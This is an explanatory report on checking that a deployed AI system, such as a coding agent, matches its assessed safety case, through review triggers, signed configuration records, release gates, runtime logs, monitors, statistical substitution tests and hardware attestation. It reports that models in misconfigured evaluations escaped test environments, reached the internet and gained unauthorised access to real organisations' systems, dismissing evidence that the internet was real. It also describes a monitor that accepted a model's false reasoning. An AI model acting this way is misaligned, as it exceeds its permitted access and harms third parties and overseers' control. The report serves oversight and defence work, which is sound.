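A rule that covers many kinds of changes doesn't have to require a full review each time. US nuclear operators record why a change didn't need prior approval, and an AI developer could similarly write a paragraph for each change explaining which claims in the safety case it might affect.

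### How broad triggers could swamp reviewers

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. If the coding agent's developer issues two releases a week and each needs a review of that size, the work comes to:

104 × 4 = 416 person-months a year

That would occupy about 35 people full time. If 500 customers each edited their system prompt once a month, they would add 6,000 changes a year, and reviewing those this thoroughly would take 2,000 people.

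Reviewing more often can also make each review worse. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that the delay had let its staff bring out the model's abilities more fully. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Anthropic was judging its own compliance, and the longer interval was also convenient for it. Its concern about quality still had some basis, because it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

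A broad trigger for review might delay safety improvements. Attackers can spread a new jailbreak within hours, and the developer may need to respond before anyone can complete a review. Anthropic's 2024 plans included rapidly retraining its classifiers, and adjusting the model's prompting if it could not fix a jailbreak immediately. A rule requiring review before every prompt edit would delay that adjustment. The developer could allow emergency changes that only tighten a safeguard, and review them afterwards for side effects.

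#### Screening changes before a full review

One compromise is to check every change quickly and fully review only those that look dangerous. OpenAI does something similar for models covered by its Preparedness Framework. They all go through automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI also expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards and need little new stress-testing.

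Suppose ten of the developer's 104 releases are dangerous, and an automated screen catches eight of them but also flags five safe ones. The developer would then need 13 full reviews instead of 104. Those 13 reviews would take 52 person-months, which four or five people could do in a year. But two dangerous releases would still reach customers.

The screen might also be much less accurate than that. Kumari reports that a paper Anthropic published in November 2026 criticised tests that use a single prompt or count refusals, because they may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A quick test of the edited coding agent could show that it still refuses to write malware but miss that it no longer asks before deleting files. The screen therefore has to test the behaviours the safety case relies on, even if that takes longer.

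Developers can also reduce the number of reviews by making each one cover more. Anthropic suggests that one analysis might cover "a broad category of models", so that a company wouldn't need a new analysis for every release. An operating envelope similarly lets one review cover a range of configurations. Both need clear boundaries. Otherwise, a developer could gradually stretch the category or envelope to include each new release.

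GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work continuously, without waiting for a trigger, with access similar to an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of such work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, these organisations may see source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Evaluators with that access could sample the changes that a developer had decided not to review and check whether those decisions were right.

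## How to check that the running system is the documented one

A developer can judge whether a change needs a new review only if it knows what is running now. Anthropic has published accounts of two cases in which its staff were wrong about what was running.

### Test environments that were not isolated

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills on simulated networks, without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released products. Apart from the model's own safety training, the main protection is the isolation of the test environment.

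Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this isolation had failed. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, although Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built them, both thought the environments had no internet access, and Anthropic had told the models so in their prompts. In six runs, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

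No one noticed the three incidents when they happened. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three, the earliest from April. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had detected the activity.

The search also missed a group of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no other case as severe.

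Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. In its fuller analysis, it found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. A model's statements about where it is running are therefore poor evidence of its configuration.

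Comparing documents would not have exposed the mistake either, because the prompt matched what both companies believed. Someone had to try to reach the internet from inside the environment. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. It now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to monitor the model's network activity in real time. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first still applies if a misconfigured network makes the second false.

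### The infrastructure bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, some Claude users got worse answers than they should have. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and aims for the same quality on all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the worse answers to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This error affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

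A separate misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. Another update exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The fault sometimes made the system exclude the most likely next word when it generated text.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler fault was especially hard to find because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic began investigating in late August, after the complaints became more frequent. It later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems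 that serve its users.

Anthropic blamed infrastructure alone, so it was probably running the intended weights. If so, a check of only the model file would have passed throughout.

Comparing a running system with a written record is the weakest way to check it. Software can do more by blocking releases or actions that break the rules, and outside tests can reduce the need to trust the developer's account.

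### Configuration records

A configuration record lists the exact parts and settings of a system. To make one for the coding agent, the developer would collect the weights, the system prompt, the tool definitions and permissions, the monitor's version and alert level, and the runtime settings. The developer would then calculate each file's hash, a short string of characters that depends on the file's entire contents. Changing one comma in the system prompt would produce a different hash.

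Someone authorized to approve the configuration then digitally signs the list, so that others can confirm who approved it and that nobody has altered it since. Whenever the agent starts, software can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the signed ones.

The table shows what this comparison might find at the customer whose agent changed over three months.

| Part | Entry in the signed record | Result three months later |
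|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights | Different |
| System prompt | Full text and its hash | Different |
| Tools | Six tools, with versions and permissions | One extra tool |
| Monitor | Software version and alert level | Same |
| Runtime settings | Reasoning effort, decoding settings and session limit | Same |
| Network access | None | Needs a connection test |

The comparison takes little time and finds all three changes, but it does not show which ones matter. A corrected spelling mistake and a deleted safety instruction both give a different hash. The developer should therefore also keep the prompt text, so that a reviewer can read what changed.

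The developer can't hash the web tool's code, because it runs on another company's computers. The developer can record only the tool's address and whatever version number the supplier reports. The entry for network access, "none", is unverified until somebody tests it. Anthropic could have signed a record with the same entry for its test environments, and the entry would have been wrong.

Such mistakes can be common in a large organisation. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as misconfiguration, broken tasks and tasks that models could cheat on. It also found that misconfigurations had caused some training runs to use models' private reasoning in a way it tries hard to avoid.

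#### What a matching hash proves

With a modern hashing method, it is practically impossible to find two different files with the same hash. A match therefore shows that the deployed snapshot is identical to the one in the record. It doesn't show that the snapshot is safe, because if the assessed snapshot tended to delete databases, an identical deployed one would too.

The hash supports only the claim that the two snapshots are the same. The safety case still has to show that the assessed agent was safe enough.

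A hash also covers only the files that someone chose to include. The compiler fault that Anthropic's update exposed in 2025 existed before the update. If Anthropic had approved the compiler with that fault, even a record that included the compiler would have shown a match.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. For example, saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash but not the numbers the model uses.

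#### Reporting which version was tested

Outsiders seldom see a developer's internal records, so they depend on what the developer publishes. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. They developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

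STREAM requires a developer to report which versions of a model it tested and whether any was identical to the one it released. The developer must also report whether the tested version had all, only some or almost none of its safeguards. If it tested only earlier or alternative versions, it must estimate how their capabilities differ from those of the released model to get full credit, though a brief description in words is enough. Other criteria cover the prompts, tools and scaffolds used in the tests, and attempts to bypass the safeguards.

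A reader can't reliably guess the effect of such differences. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two of these tests with its safeguards than without them, which suggests that removing its refusals may have weakened the model.

A follow-up study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report. No report gave full details of how the developer had elicited the model's capabilities, so a reader could not have reconstructed the assessed configuration.

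The three researchers had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might grade the reports differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. Their sample is small and old by the standards of this field, and they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

STREAM assesses how well a developer reports its tests, not whether the tests were good or the report is true. If the developer must withhold sensitive details, it can show them to an independent organisation and publish that organisation's confirmation. But even an accurate report describes the system at release, and it may be out of date a week later if the developer edits the prompt.

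### Release gates and living safety cases

A release gate is an automatic check that a new version must pass before it reaches users. Developers can connect the gate to a dynamic (or living) safety case, in which each claim is linked to current evidence. When a part changes or a measurement gets worse, software flags the claims that depend on it.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a system that stores each piece of evidence as a small record that software can read. The record contains the property tested, a description, the measure, the result, the test conditions, a link to the test log, and a hash of the file tested. The hash prevents someone from attaching an old result to a new model unnoticed.

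The developer also writes rules for combining these records. Some calculate how a result changes when engineers alter a part. Others make one claim depend on another, so that a high test score counts only if the training run finished properly. After a change, software needs to recheck only the claims that depend on the changed part. The gate compares the results with the developer's policy and allows or blocks the release.

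For the coding agent, the claim that the monitor catches 95% of harmful actions would depend on the snapshot, the system prompt and the monitor. Loading a new snapshot would make the old result out of date, and the gate would stop the release until the developer repeated the trials.

#### A worked example and its weak points

Zhao illustrates the method with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The original 8,000 documents have an accuracy score of 0.95. Engineers add 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with a score of 0.80. The software calculates the new score as a weighted average:

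(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

The average is correct, but it could mislead a reviewer. If all the new documents are about tax, someone who asks about tax gets answers from material that scored 0.80. A developer who set the limit at 0.90 would let this update through.

Once the chatbot is running, software checks a sample of its answers. In the example, the rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. The policy requires an alert at 3% and a rollback to the previous version above 4%, so both happen. The sample contains 1,000 answers, so the 5% figure has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The true rate could be slightly below the 4% rollback threshold, but it is very probably above the 3% alert threshold.

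According to Zhao's abstract, the case study demonstrates blocking non-compliant deployments, but the worked example shows an alert and a rollback after release. The example is a single illustration with chosen numbers, so it explains how the method could work but not how many bad releases it would catch.

A gate can miss a dependency that nobody entered. The coding agent's pauses for confirmation gave staff time to respond, so the monitoring claim depended on them. If the developer never entered that dependency, the gate would allow the prompt edit that reduced the pauses.

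#### What passed Anthropic's checks in 2026

In practice, release checks can also miss problems because their tests are too narrow. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026, while the service customers use to build their own products was unaffected.

One change added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's replies. The line passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

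Another change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

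In the third change, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort, then reversed the decision after users objected. A configuration record would have listed this change and the prompt edit, but not their effects on quality.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version, because employees who use an experimental version may be testing a configuration that no customer has.

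### Enforcement while the system runs

A release gate checks a system before it starts work. Other software can check each action as it happens and enforce the coding agent's operating envelope. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's scaffold should block dangerous actions and require evidence before accepting a task as finished.

The scaffold keeps a log of the agent's actions, including tool calls, file changes and human approvals. Each entry has a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an entry, the hashes of all later entries no longer match.

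For a bug fix, the scaffold would require four entries: the change to the file, a run of the developer's tests, a result showing that they passed, and a saved version of the code linked to that result. The agent's statement that it fixed the bug would not count, because the scaffold can't check it independently. Ng and colleagues use the term "hard evidence" for evidence that software can check without relying on the agent's word.

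A study of 12 public agent systems found that 11 recorded tool outputs and nine recorded file changes. Only two documented a gate of this kind, and one of those was a benchmark. The study relied on public documentation, so some of the other systems may have had gates that their makers did not describe.

Ng and colleagues also reviewed 52 reported AI safety incidents. They judged that a working scaffold with several layers of protection could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11 more. They made these judgements in hindsight, when it is easier to design a barrier, and nobody replayed the incidents with the protections in place.

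The event types that Ng and colleagues list do not include a change of model or system prompt, so a log could be complete by their standard even if the coding agent's developer had replaced the model halfway through a session. The developer could fix this by recording the configuration at the start of the session and logging every change to it.

A chain of hashes doesn't reveal an action that the scaffold never logged. Someone who controls the whole log could also edit an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. Sending the latest hash to an outside organisation every few minutes would make such an edit much easier to detect, because the recalculated chain would no longer match the hashes that organisation holds.

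#### Tests of live monitoring

After its misconfigured evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. These steps could limit the damage even when everyone is wrong about the configuration.

Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, and reported that the new blocking monitors reliably detected this kind of behaviour. The classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents in its first report, and the classifiers that protect Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

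Some monitors that examine a model's reasoning after the event would have missed one incident, in which the model wrote repeatedly that its environment was a simulation and the monitor accepted its reasoning. A monitor that relies on the agent for information about the configuration can repeat the agent's mistake. It would be safer to get that information from the network, for instance by checking which addresses the agent has contacted.

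### Checks from outside the company

Records, gates and monitors usually belong to the company whose system they check. An outside organisation can reduce reliance on the company's own checks if it gets enough access. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. The investigation has already helped expose one mistake, since Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing material for the investigators.

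Most customers will never have such access. They can send requests to a model and read the answers, but can't see which model produced them.

#### Testing for a substituted model

A customer might suspect that a provider has replaced the documented model with a cheaper one or a newer snapshot. To check, a tester needs a set of prompts and a sample of the assessed version's answers to them. If the weights are public, the tester can produce that sample on its own computers. Otherwise, the tester needs answers that someone collected when the assessed version was known to be running.

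The tester sends the running service the same prompts, with the same settings, that were used on the documented system, then calculates whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The tester can compare a single measure, such as the refusal rate, or the wording of the answers. Comparing the wording may reveal that the model was substituted even when both models refuse equally often.

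Suppose the assessed version refuses 99% of harmful requests and the tester wants to detect a version that refuses 98%. That one-point drop doubles the share of harmful requests the model answers, from 1% to 2%.

The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. For a test that looks for a change in either direction, these choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. The number of prompts for each version is:

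*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.02) / (0.99 − 0.98)²

*n* ≈ 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The tester therefore needs about 2,300 answers from each version, or 4,600 in total, and would still miss the drop one time in five. The prompts should also differ from one another, as in the test runs for a new release.

Smaller changes require far more prompts:

| Refusal rate of the running version | Prompts needed per version |
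|---|---|
| 97% | about 770 |
| 98% | about 2,300 |
| 98.5% | about 7,700 |
| 98.9% | about 163,000 |

A fault that affects only some requests is even harder to find. Suppose that 16% of requests go to a version that refuses 98% of harmful requests, and the rest go to the correct version, which refuses 99%. The overall refusal rate is then 98.84%, and a tester needs about 65,000 prompts per version to detect the difference. If only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the tester needs about 24 million. Anthropic misrouted these shares of traffic in 2025, but the refusal rates are invented. The example helps explain how ordinary testing can miss a real fault while users, who send far more requests than any tester, begin to complain.

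Anthropic's routing also made testing harder, because once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. A tester who sent every prompt in one conversation might therefore reach only one server. Spreading the prompts over many conversations and several days would work better.

The choice of test can matter more than the number of prompts. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on one version of a virology test. On a harder version that required selecting every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who used only the easier version could have mistaken one model for the other.

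Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A tester who ran this comparison every week would get two or three a year, on average, from a system that had not changed. The tester could repeat the test with new prompts after a suspicious result, before accusing the provider. Identical weights can also give slightly different answers on different chips, so a tester who compares exact wording may mistake a change of hardware for a change of model.

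A positive result shows that something about the service has changed, but not what. The cause could be the weights, the system prompt, a filter or a runtime setting, and the new version may be safer than the old one. A negative result covers only the behaviour that the prompts tested. A dishonest provider could also recognise the tester's account and give it the documented model. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's deliberate manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning about what companies may do. Testers can make themselves harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts and prompts that resemble normal work.

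#### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation gives an outsider evidence about the software on a particular machine, so they don't have to rely only on the operator's word. It requires a chip with a secret key that the operator can't read or copy. The outsider also needs a list of expected hashes, ideally from an organisation that assessed the system.

The check has four steps:

1. As the machine starts, it calculates hashes of its basic software, the program that runs the model and, if the designers have included them, the weights and system prompt.
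2. The outsider sends a random number, which prevents the operator from replaying an old reply.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
4. The outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's public records and compares the hashes with its list.

The weights can stay secret because the outsider sees only their hash. For example, an evaluator could test the coding agent's snapshot under a confidentiality agreement and publish its hash. A customer could then confirm that a server had loaded the same snapshot.

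Attestation is stronger evidence of identity than a statistical test, since a single different number in the weights would change the hash. But like any other hash check, it can't show that the snapshot is safe. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, the chip's design and whoever supplied the expected hashes. An attacker who extracted the secret key could forge the replies.

The signed reply covers only what the machine measured. If the operator loads a new system prompt after the machine starts, the reply won't include it unless the software measures prompts too. The reply also doesn't cover what the outside web tool will return. A reply from one server is no evidence about the thousands of others that might answer the customer's next request, so the customer's connection has to be tied to a machine that has passed the check.

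Even a hash check might not have caught the misrouting in 2025. The servers for longer inputs could have been running exactly the software Anthropic had approved for them. If so, every hash would have matched. The customer would also have needed to know which configuration was supposed to answer its request.
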